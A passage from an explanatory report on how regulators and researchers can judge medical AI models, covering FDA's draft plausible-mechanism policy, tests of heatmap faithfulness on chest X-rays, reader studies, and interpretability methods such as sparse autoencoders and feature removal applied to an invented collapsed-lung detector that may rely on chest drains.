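4. The company confirms that the therapy reached or edited its target.
5. Patients' clinical outcomes, or the course of their disease, improve.

The draft does not change the legal standard for approval, as the law firm AGG emphasises in *New Frontier*. A company still needs one adequate and well-controlled investigation plus confirmatory evidence. The investigation can be very small and can compare treated patients with the known course of the disease instead of a placebo group, but the company has to show that other treatments or natural variation can't reasonably explain the improvement.

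The requirement for better outcomes keeps the framework from repeating the mistake in CAST. Encainide and flecainide changed the heartbeat as their makers intended, but no trial that counted deaths could have shown an improvement. FDA may still grant these therapies accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit.

Evidence of mechanism can count for more once FDA has approved a first version of a product. According to European Pharmaceutical Review, the agency says a "highly supported" plausible mechanism could then justify adding versions for patients whose mutations were not in the trial. This use of mechanism requires an existing clinical result, which it extends to new patients.

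### What FDA has made final

Neither policy appears to be final. FDA's website still listed the plausible mechanism guidance as a draft in June 2026 and the evidence guidance as a draft in August. FDA received 154 comments on the plausible mechanism draft, according to RAPS's *Pharma industry wants clarity on plausible mechanism program*, and several groups asked FDA to include diseases that are less rare.

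In May, AJMC's *Makary to Resign as FDA Commissioner* (2026) reported that Makary was stepping down. In a statement for a July hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), Representative Diana DeGette complained that FDA had announced major policies in journal articles and podcasts, leaving researchers unsure what was official. The new acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, disowned that practice in a letter to DeGette, which FDA did not release (BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary’s informal policy pronouncements* (2026)). RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* reports that the disowned policies included the plausible mechanism "pathway", which Makary and Prasad had described in a 2025 article. FDA issued the February and June drafts separately for public comment, so they presumably still stand as proposals.

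FDA has since continued in the same direction. In October it announced a plan to "reimagine" how it regulates treatments for rare diseases (Jensen, 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*) and published another draft on individualised gene editing (RAPS, *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products*). On December 1, Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reported another change in FDA's leadership, so the drafts could still change or stall.

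### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

These rules are for drugs, and device law has no matching category of confirmatory evidence. A deeper problem with applying them to AI is that a model's mechanism only links an input to an output, whereas a drug's mechanism links the treatment to the patient's health through a change in the body. The invented detector's mechanism, for example, starts with an X-ray and ends with a score, before anything has happened to the patient.

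Researchers could understand a model perfectly and still have no reason to think it useful, as with a detector that finds only chest drains. Epic's first sepsis model performed poorly even though its formula was simple enough for a person to follow.

The detector's computations help patients only if the sign that the network uses indicates undetected disease and someone acts on the score in a way that helps. Medical knowledge can establish the first condition if the network uses the edge of the lung. The second depends on what radiologists and other doctors do with the alert, which no experiment on the network can show.

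In one respect, mechanistic evidence about AI can be better than its equivalent for drugs. Researchers can switch off the invented detector's drain feature and rerun the same X-ray as often as necessary, on an exact copy of the software the company will sell, whereas they can't block one of a drug's effects in a patient and rerun the same heart attack. Howick's concern about incomplete knowledge still applies, because the network might also detect drains in some other way, but researchers can look for that with more experiments, at no risk to patients.

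London's argument also has a weakness that the comparison obscures. When the mechanism is unknown, a drug still acts on human biology, which is much the same from one hospital to the next, but a network may depend on local equipment or habits, as the pneumonia networks that recognised the hospital did.

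## Testing heatmaps and other after-the-fact explanations in radiology

The makers of the hypothetical collapsed-lung detector could easily add heatmaps to their approval application, and the heatmaps would probably look convincing. Before counting them as evidence, a reviewer would want to know whether they accurately reflect how the network works and whether they help the doctors who see them. These are separate questions, because a doctor can misread an accurate heatmap or find a false one reassuring. Researchers, who usually call heatmaps "saliency maps", have tested both, often on chest X-rays.

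### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM, one of the best-known methods, for convolutional networks, a common type of image-reading network. These networks pass many small filters over an image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded in each part of the image. In the invented detector, one feature map might respond to the edge of the lung and another to tubes. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, where the filters respond to complex patterns and the grid still records where those patterns are.

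For a detector with a single score *y* and feature maps *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, the method comes down to two formulas:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

In words, the software does the following:

1. It runs the X-ray through the network and records the score and all the feature maps.
2. For each square (i, j) of each feature map, it calculates how fast the score would change if the number in that square rose slightly. This is the gradient, ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
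3. It averages the gradients over all Z squares of a feature map. The average, αₖ, is that map's weight.
4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results together, square by square.
5. It replaces every negative total with zero, which is what the function ReLU does.
6. It stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it in.

The addition in step 4 hides how much each map contributed to the total, which is what the reviewer of the invented detector most needs to know. If the lung-edge map has a weight of 0.5 and the tube map a weight of 0.25, a square where their values are 2 and 4 has a total of 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2. A square where the values are 4 and 0 also has a total of 2. Both squares get the same colour, although half of the first total came from a drain.

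The grid is also coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it had 14 × 14 squares. On an X-ray 35 cm wide, each square would be 2.5 cm wide, enough to contain both the edge of a lung and a drain.

Step 5 hides anything that lowered the score. Selvaraju and colleagues did this to show only the evidence for a given answer. But if the detector missed a collapsed lung because something else on the X-ray lowered the score, the heatmap would not show what lowered it.

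Grad-CAM uses gradients inside the network to estimate how a tiny change in each feature map would affect the output. It does not switch any features off to measure the actual effect.

### Scrambling the network

A faithful heatmap has to depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps do by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and redrawing the heatmap after each layer. If the heatmap hardly changed, it could not have been a faithful explanation of the trained network.

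In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They give the medical example of someone assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanations stayed the same, they would reveal nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

Grad-CAM and a simpler method that colours each pixel by its gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which produces sharp, detailed pictures, failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues had created by combining Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation to overcome Grad-CAM's coarseness, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues showed that the failing methods' pictures looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the shapes in an image without using a trained model. On the invented detector's X-rays, such a filter would trace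 the edge of a collapsed lung whatever the network was doing.

Looking at the heatmaps was a poor way to spot the problem. With some other methods, the bird in a test photograph was still recognisable in the heatmap after the researchers scrambled several blocks of the network.

A heatmap that passes this test depends on the network's weights, but it can still highlight the wrong part of the image. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to heatmaps from a new network design and finds that they change a great deal when the network's weights are scrambled. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", which is a stronger claim than the test can support.

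Failing the test is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results depend on the images and the task. It uses images containing two objects, with one network trained to identify the first and another trained to identify the second. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network was trained to identify, and its maps for these networks looked different from its maps for a random network.

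This two-object design is more useful to a device reviewer than scrambling, because the researchers know in advance what a correct heatmap should show. The makers of the invented detector could copy it by training one network to find chest drains and another to find collapsed lungs in patients without drains, then running both on X-rays that show a drain and a collapsed lung. If the two networks' heatmaps looked alike, the makers could not use that heatmap method to argue that their product ignores drains.

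### Heatmaps against radiologists' outlines

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heatmap methods on networks for chest X-rays. One of their two public collections had 10,675 images for collapsed lung, and the other had 14,863 for pneumonia. They asked whether each heatmap overlapped with the marked area of disease, whether it changed when they scrambled the network, and whether it stayed similar when they trained the same network again or used a different design. Every method failed at least one test. These are some of the results for collapsed lung:

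| Method | Matched the outlines better than a fixed template | Changed enough after scrambling | Stayed similar after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | No | Yes | No |
| Guided backpropagation | No | Yes | No |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No | Yes | Yes |
| XRAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Four other gradient methods | No | No | No |

The fixed template was the average of all the outlines in the training and validation images, so it was the same for every patient. Each map received a score from 0 to 1, which was higher the more of the outlined area it covered and lower the more it spilled outside. The template scored 0.142, and Grad-CAM did not do significantly better. XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions of the image, scored highest among the heatmap methods at 0.224. A network trained to draw the outlines scored 0.404, and Arun and colleagues recommend that kind of network for showing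 doctors where the disease is.

XRAI located the disease best but failed the scrambling test, so the most plausible heatmaps were not the ones most sensitive to the network. Guided backpropagation passed in this study after failing in the earlier one. Arun and colleagues used different images and a different pass mark. To pass, the scrambled network's heatmap had to resemble the original less than two different patients' heatmaps resembled each other. A company would therefore have to run the test on its own network rather than just cite a published result for its heatmap method.

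The retraining test is harder to interpret because two networks trained separately may rely on different features, in which case faithful heatmaps should differ. Arun and colleagues accept that the maps need not match, but consider some consistency desirable.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten kinds of finding, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings for comparison. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap with the reference outlines was about a quarter worse than the comparison group's. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places.

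One of the ten findings was "support devices", which covers tubes and other equipment. The network could tell very accurately whether an X-ray showed a device (AUC 0.969), but the hottest point of the heatmap landed on the device only 36% of the time. This result suggests that the reviewer of the invented detector could easily be wrong to conclude, from a few heatmaps with no colour on the drains, that the network ignored them.

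Overlap with a radiologist's outline measures how plausible a heatmap is, which is different from how faithful it is. The invented detector shows why. The radiologist outlines the collapsed lung, and most of the drain lies outside that outline:

| What the detector relies on | What the heatmap highlights | Overlap with the outline | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the lung | Edge of the lung | High | Yes |
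| Edge of the lung | Drain | Low | No |
| Drain | Edge of the lung | High | No |
| Drain | Drain | Low | Yes |

If the detector relies on drains, the false heatmap gets a higher overlap score than the true one. A reviewer would already need to know what the detector relies on to judge faithfulness from the score. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, using chest tubes as their example. Saporta and colleagues say they can't tell whether a poor match is caused by the heatmap or the network.

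Other tests measure faithfulness more directly by changing the image. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* describes a test that starts with only the parts of an X-ray the heatmap ranks highest, then adds back more of the image and tracks the network's output. With a good heatmap, the output should recover quickly. On chest X-rays, Grad-CAM scored 0.594, lower than randomly selected parts of the image (0.683), while the best method scored 0.735.

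The paper advises caution with this test because the results contradict a visual assessment, in which Grad-CAM's heatmaps looked more focused. This reason is weak because a focused heatmap may only look more plausible. A better reason is that an X-ray with most of its content missing is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network's score for it may be unreliable.

### Experiments with readers

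A faithful heatmap could still be useless to a doctor. The best-known test of this is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read short case histories, with X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

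Everyone first saw two cases without AI and then six with AI advice. In three of the six, the advice came from a standard model, and in the other three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Chance decided whether a participant also saw heatmaps. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and it changed as follows, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals:

| Source of advice | Advice alone | Advice with heatmap |
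|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heatmaps reduced the harm from biased advice by 2.3 points, but the interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect. Even with a 7.2-point reduction, participants would have done worse than with no AI.

The heatmaps seem to have been reasonably faithful in this case. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. For one patient without pneumonia, its heatmap highlighted the bones, which become less dense with age, rather than the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. If the makers of the invented detector offered heatmaps as a safeguard against reliance on drains, a reviewer could reasonably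 ask for a reader study showing that doctors notice when a heatmap highlights the wrong area.

The type of explanation can matter when the AI's advice is correct. In 2022, researchers asked 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, to each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Half of the experiment used "local" explanations, which were boxes around the important parts of the X-ray. The other half used "global" explanations, which compared the X-ray with a typical example of the suggested diagnosis.

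With correct advice, physicians reached the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time when they saw boxes and 85.3% when they saw typical examples. With wrong advice, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, and the experiment did not show a difference. Physicians also agreed with the advice more quickly when it came with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. All the advice came with an explanation, so these results can't show whether boxes are better than no explanation.

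Two of the eight X-rays showed a collapsed lung. When the advice was correct, physicians made the right diagnosis in 297 of 313 readings (95%). When the advice was pneumonia instead, they did so in 26 of 115 (23%). Radiologists had written the advice and created the explanations by hand to imitate a good AI system, so unreliable heatmap software did not cause these errors.

More recent research has examined explanations in words. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

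Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis alone (0.3 to 14.2). After adjustment for experience and expertise, the advantage over the diagnosis alone was 7.0 points and no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 was also right more often when it had to write out its reasoning, in 80% of cases instead of 75%. Among cases in which its output was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, but this restriction also removed the cases in which the AI made the most difference.

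Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their suggestion that reasoning helps radiologists catch the model's errors. When both diagnosis and explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model in 30.4% of cases with reasoning and 30.6% with the diagnosis alone. With the list of five, they followed the first suggestion in 80% of such cases. The experiment also didn't test whether the written steps matched the computation that produced the diagnosis, so the steps could have persuaded radiologists even if they didn't match it.

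The wider literature is growing but still weak. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and called this research "methodologically fragile". In these studies, heatmaps and similar methods were more clearly linked to clinicians' opinions of the AI than to their decisions.

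In several studies in the review, explanations based on examples or medical concepts gave better results. This partly conflicts with the 2022 experiment, in which boxes worked better than typical examples. The best format probably depends on the task and the reader, so evidence from one device can't establish which format is best for another.

### The "false hope" debate

The dispute over whether medicine should rely on such explanations began before most of these experiments. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that explainable AI was a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. A heatmap shows which part of the image mattered but not which feature in that part. The doctor has to infer the feature, and will tend to assume that the network used the same one a doctor would have. They preferred thorough validation on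 data from inside and outside the developer's hospitals, and warned against making explainability a requirement.

Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and Glenn Cohen reached a similar conclusion in *Science* the same year. They pointed out that an explanation often comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the first one's outputs, so it may reveal little about how the first model works. They wanted regulators to focus on safety and effectiveness, with clinical trials where appropriate. Their description of a second model fits methods like LIME better than Grad-CAM, which uses the network's own gradients. But Grad-CAM also simplifies the network, so a reviewer would still have to check what the simplification leaves out.

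Julia Amann and colleagues had argued the opposite in 2020, drawing on law, ethics and medicine as well as computer science. They argued that leaving explainability out of clinical AI threatens core values of medicine. Patients need to understand the basis of a recommendation before they can consent to it, and doctors need a way to work out who is right when they disagree with the software. Amann and colleagues expected explanations to help more with systematic errors than with random ones.

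Jabbour and colleagues later tested systematic errors and found no clear benefit, which weakens the argument about disagreements. The argument about consent is harder to refute with an experiment on accuracy, because it concerns what doctors owe their patients. But it also depends on the explanation being faithful, since a patient has not been properly informed if the doctor points to the edge of the lung when the software detected a drain.

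The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin shares the critics' distrust of post-hoc explanations, but unlike them, she concludes that high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models. In a 2019 article, she argued that if an explanation always matched what the original model computed, nobody would need the original model. If it doesn't always match, it is wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. As Arun and colleagues summarise the argument, interpretable models are, contrary to a common assumption, not necessarily less accurate, especially if the data consist of meaningful features.

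Unlike lab results and patients' ages, the pixels of an X-ray are not meaningful features. Researchers have tried to apply Rudin's approach to images with designs such as *MedicalPatchNet*, a "self-explainable" chest X-ray classifier that works on separate patches of the image, making the result easier to trace to particular patches. This doesn't fully solve the problem for the invented detector, because if one patch contained both a drain and the edge of the lung, a person still could not tell which had produced that patch's score.

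The philosopher Thomas Grote also sees interpretable models as more promising than the other strategies compared in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), which include post-hoc explanation and reliance on a model's track record. Grote argues that opacity is a problem when it makes it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings or that clinicians and software make good decisions together. A regulator who agrees must still decide whether to approve the many devices that use opaque networks.

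### Auditing many cases at once

The best reply to the critics is that an explanation too unreliable for decisions about one patient can still help audit a model across many patients. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam largely accept this. They object to using explanations for individual decisions, but see a role for them in developing and auditing models. In *Solving the 'black box'*, Ridley quotes a similarly limited conclusion from Saporta's team, that heatmaps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

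Suppose a heatmap method highlights the drain in 70% of X-rays when a detector relies on drains, and in 20% when it doesn't. If a reviewer initially thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, one heatmap with a highlighted drain raises the probability that the detector relies on drains from 50% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 78%, which is suggestive but far from certain. With 100 X-rays, the reviewer would expect about 70 highlighted drains if the detector relies on them and about 20 if it doesn't, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart.

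Pooling heatmaps from many X-rays works only if the method's mistakes vary from one X-ray to the next. A method that behaved like an edge detector might highlight the drain in 70% of X-rays whatever the network relied on. In that case, 10,000 heatmaps would be no more informative than one. The auditor therefore needs to know how the method behaves on networks when the features they rely on are already known, which the two-object experiments measure.

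A more ambitious kind of audit replaces heatmaps with generated images. In 2023 Alex DeGrave, whose earlier work had exposed shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors, and colleagues published an audit of five AI classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. They used generative AI to alter skin photographs so that a classifier would change its answer while the rest of the image stayed as similar as possible. Dermatologists then compared the altered versions and described the differences in medical terms.

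Across many images, the audit found that the classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in a mole. They also relied on features that should not matter, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A heatmap would not easily reveal a problem with colour balance, because colour balance affects the whole image rather than a particular part of it.

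Another advantage over a heatmap is that the method changes the image and measures the effect on the classifier's answer, which tests what causes that answer to change. It isn't mechanistic evidence, because it doesn't change the network's internals. It also makes good use of medical expertise, since dermatologists can describe a change in pigment much better than they can interpret a coloured overlay.

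The company that makes the invented detector could generate altered versions of several hundred X-rays, some that the detector scores higher and some that it scores lower, and ask radiologists what had changed. If drains kept appearing in the high-scoring versions, the company would have good reason to suspect that the detector relied on them. But the image-generating software might alter several things at once, such as adding a drain and sharpening the edge of the lung, and it might be unable to draw some features realistically. The company would then have to change the drain alone, or compare real patients with and without drains, to find out how much the detector depended on it.

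## Examining the internals of a medical model

The makers of the hypothetical collapsed-lung detector could examine and alter the network itself instead of altering X-rays. They would have to find out whether the network contains information about chest drains and whether it uses that information to reach its score.

Suppose the network's last layer held only two numbers for each X-ray, one for how far the edge of the lung has moved and one for how visible a drain is. If the network calculates its score as 2 × edge + 0 × drain, the information about drains is present but doesn't affect the score. If it calculates 1 × edge + 3 × drain, it relies heavily on drains. Both networks would hold the same two numbers, so someone who saw only those numbers couldn't tell which network used the drain information. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of numbers in each layer and usually spread a feature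 across many of them.

### Four ways to look inside

A probe can show only that information is present. To test for drains, a researcher trains a probe on one layer's activations for X-rays with and without drains. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. If the probe can tell which new X-rays show drains, that layer contains information about drains.

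*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can still contain information about a feature while relying on it much less. The researchers, from the interpretability company Goodfire, trained a network to tell land birds from water birds in photographs where the background always matched the bird. Accuracy in the worst group, such as water birds on land, was 51.6%. Adding a penalty for relying on the background raised this to at least 93%, and with some versions of the penalty a probe could still detect the background almost perfectly.

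A failed probe doesn't prove that information is absent. In the same bird experiments, Fel and colleagues used a standard method to erase information about the background from one layer. A linear probe then did little better than guessing (AUC 0.59), but a more flexible probe had an AUC above 0.98, and a linear probe worked again within two layers. Bad labels can also make a probe's results misleading. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five X-rays by eye, and three showed a drain that the automatic labels had missed.

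A researcher has to suspect drains before building a probe for them, whereas a sparse autoencoder can turn up features that nobody suspected. It is a separate network that rewrites the activations *x* from one layer as a list of features *z*, then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. *SCALE* (2026), a study of cancer slides, uses a typical version:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

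The autoencoder learns the values of W and b. The first part of the loss is the squared difference between the real and rebuilt activations. The second part adds up the feature values, so training favours descriptions in which most features are zero, and λ controls how strongly it does so. The full loss averages both parts over many examples. As *Position* (2025) explains, ordinary autoencoders often compress data into fewer numbers, but a sparse one can have more features than inputs. In *SCALE*, 1,536 activations for each tile of a slide became 12,288 possible features.

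A sparse autoencoder keeps only a few features active at once, so each tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a tube. Researchers name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. The autoencoder's training loss doesn't include the model's diagnosis, so a feature can be named accurately and still have no effect on that diagnosis. The autoencoder alone therefore shows only that the model represents the tube, but researchers can then switch the feature off to test whether it affects the diagnosis.

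Activation patching tests whether the network uses information contained in its internal state. A researcher runs the network on one X-ray with a drain and one without, then copies part of the internal state from one run into the other. If the score changes, the copied part contains something the network uses. The two X-rays should differ as little as possible apart from the drain, or the patch will also copy other differences.

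The result also depends on where the researcher patches. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) applied patching to language models that wrote short stories about patients. For some conditions, the models generated far too many patients of one race, such as Asian patients with hepatitis B. Patching a single layer changed the patients' race less than their gender, and patching neighbouring layers together worked better. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the finding by saying that information about gender is localised and information about race is more distributed. If patching one layer has no effect, the network may still use the same information from elsewhere.

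A concept bottleneck is built into a model's design, rather than applied to a finished model. The network first scores a list of named concepts, such as "drain present" and "lung edge displaced", and then calculates its answer from those scores. If the answer depends on nothing else, a person can change "drain present" from 1 to 0 and see exactly what difference it makes. But some designs also let information bypass the concepts. In those models, the scores show only which concepts the network rated as present, and someone has to change a score and check the answer to find out whether that concept affected it.

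### Removing the drain feature from the invented detector

The makers of the invented detector could combine these methods as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on activations from a late layer of the detector.
2. Among patients with a collapsed lung, look for a feature that is much more active when there is a drain. Comparing only patients with the disease helps avoid picking a feature for the collapse itself.
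3. Ask a radiologist to check what the feature responds to on new X-rays.
4. Set the feature to zero everywhere in the image, rebuild the activations and let the network finish its calculation.
5. Measure sensitivity again, at the same threshold, for patients with and without drains.

Experiments that remove a feature from a medical model would need controls. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a classifier of aircraft photographs, uses two that would suit a medical device. One removes a random feature instead of the chosen one. The other passes the activations through the autoencoder without removing anything, because an imperfect reconstruction can change the classifier's answer by itself.

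Suppose the company got these results:

| Version of the network | Sensitivity with drains | Sensitivity without drains |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 60% |
| Rebuilt by the autoencoder, nothing removed | 94% | 59% |
| Random feature removed | 94% | 59% |
| Drain feature removed | 66% | 58% |

Removing the drain feature lowered performance by 28 percentage points among patients with drains and 1 point among the others, so the company could no longer claim that its detector ignores drains. The reviewer would already have known about the gap between 95% and 60% from ordinary testing, but it might also have arisen because patients with drains had larger collapses, which are easier to see. The experiment shows that most of the gap comes from the drain feature.

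If sensitivity among patients with drains had stayed at 94%, the claim would still be unproven, because the network might represent drains in several features. The company would have to remove every drain feature it could find, then check that even a flexible probe could no longer detect drains in the altered activations. If removing the feature had also cut sensitivity among patients without drains, the feature would probably be responding to something besides drains.

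### A real network trained on drains

Fel and colleagues tested something very close to the invented detector. They took 1,152 X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, chosen so that every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. They trained a simple scoring layer on top of an existing X-ray network, then tested it on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of collapsed lung and drain. Accuracy in the worst of these four groups was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% when the training X-rays were balanced.

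To look for the cause, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated patients with and without a collapsed lung. They gave these to an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, without any labels for drains. When they asked it which features marked a tube or line, it gave high scores to 24. When they asked more generally for cues that were not evidence of a collapsed lung, it gave high scores to 38, including features for heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image and the image's border. A company could learn from this list about cues it had not considered, such as heart-monitor leads.

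The researchers then retrained the scoring layer with a penalty on reliance. Its simplest form is:

loss = task error + λ × average of (∇s · v)²

Here *v* is the direction in which the activations move when a drain appears, and ∇s · v is how fast the score *s* changes along that direction. The network can still represent drains, but training penalizes it for using them. With the features the AI model had chosen, several versions of this method matched or beat balanced training. This is good causal evidence, because discouraging the use of those features repaired much of the fault.

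The repaired detector was still poor, since 56% is barely better than chance. With 25 patients in a group, the 95% confidence interval around that figure runs from about 37% to 73%, so the experiment can't reliably rank the methods that scored close to 56%. The training data were also more extreme than any hospital's, since hospitals also see patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain.

### Features in X-ray, mammography and pathology models

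Much of the other recent work examines which features are present in a model. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, found that ten features could recover up to 87.8% of performance on downstream tasks. Those ten features therefore contain most of the useful information, but the original model may not rely on them. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, used correlations, entropy and automatic naming to evaluate features from MedCLIP, the model that Pedersen and colleagues probed. None of these methods involves changing the model. In pathology, *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) tests whether a model has features for particular kinds of cell.

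In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on Mammo-CLIP, a model for breast X-rays. Keeping about ten of the most active features was often enough to nearly restore the model's original AUC. Removing more than ten made the AUC fall sharply, so the model clearly uses features from that group.

Nakka also found a feature that responded to the background of the image and took this as evidence that the model partly relies on a confounder. But the feature was active whether or not the breast contained suspicious calcium deposits, and Nakka removed features only in groups, so the experiment doesn't show that this feature affected any answer. *Mammo-FM* (2025) uses a design that would suit a reviewer better. It ranks individual features by comparing the predicted cancer risk with and without each one.

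Researchers have also run causal tests on pathology models. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) matches features in a prostate cancer grading system to tissue patterns that pathologists had marked, then intervenes on the features to establish their contribution to the model's predictions. *SCALE* alters features to work out what would have to be different about a whole slide for the model to give another answer.

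In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. They had a language model describe each feature that a sparse autoencoder found in MAIRA-2, then scored how well the description predicted when the feature would be active. A feature for placing or removing chest tubes scored 0.96 out of 1. Only 1.8% of the 16,384 features scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, the score expected by chance.

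Bouzid and colleagues then amplified some of the best-described features and compared MAIRA-2's new reports with the originals. Unintended changes were more common than intended ones. In one case, they amplified a feature for notifying doctors of findings by telephone, and the reported finding changed from no collapsed lung to a small collapsed lung. If the makers of the invented detector ran this kind of test, they would have to report every change, including the unintended ones.

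*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) contains the clearest case of confusing presence with use. An attention head is a component that determines which parts of an image a network combines. Muhumuza and Kalenzi checked all 144 heads in a general image network and found one that focused on text in the corner of the image, rather than the lungs, in 62% of 200 X-rays. When they painted over the text with realistic texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in the affected images, so the text did cause the head to focus on the corner.

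Muhumuza and Kalenzi then removed the head from a version of the network trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had focused on the corner and 5.2% of the others. Removing three suspicious heads together changed the diagnosis in 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. They conclude that the network also stores the shortcut elsewhere, and that ordinary output tests cannot detect it.

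Their results fit a simpler explanation equally well, that the head responds to the text but the diagnosis doesn't depend on it. They argue that the head's strong response to text rules this out, but a strong response shows only that the information is present. A direct test would be to paint over the text and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it didn't, a reviewer would have little reason to worry about the head.

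### Features in clinical language models

In *Beyond Explainability*, Khosravi, a radiologist in training, describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. Researchers gave a language model the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain below the ribs, and had it choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal feature for pre-eclampsia, it chose decreased appetite instead, which would fit a problem with the bile ducts. This is convincing evidence that the model used the feature to make its choice, but it covers only one question in one model.

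In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for features linked to race in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They found one in each model that responded to words such as "African American". In hospital notes, these features also responded to mentions of incarceration, gunshot wounds and, in the smaller model, cocaine.

The researchers then amplified these features while the models read 500 hospital summaries and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Amplifying features for white patients changed the share by −1 point in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. None of the models' written explanations cited race as a reason, so reading them would not have exposed the problem.

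Amplifying a feature shows that it can affect an answer, but researchers have to remove it to learn how much it normally does. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model for stories about patients who abused cocaine, 88% of the patients were Black. Removing the feature cut this to 46%, while asking the model to avoid stereotypes cut it only to 64%. Removing the feature worked less well on more realistic tasks with patients' notes. A company could therefore find a biased feature and still have no reliable way to correct the bias.

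### An attempt to correct missed emergencies

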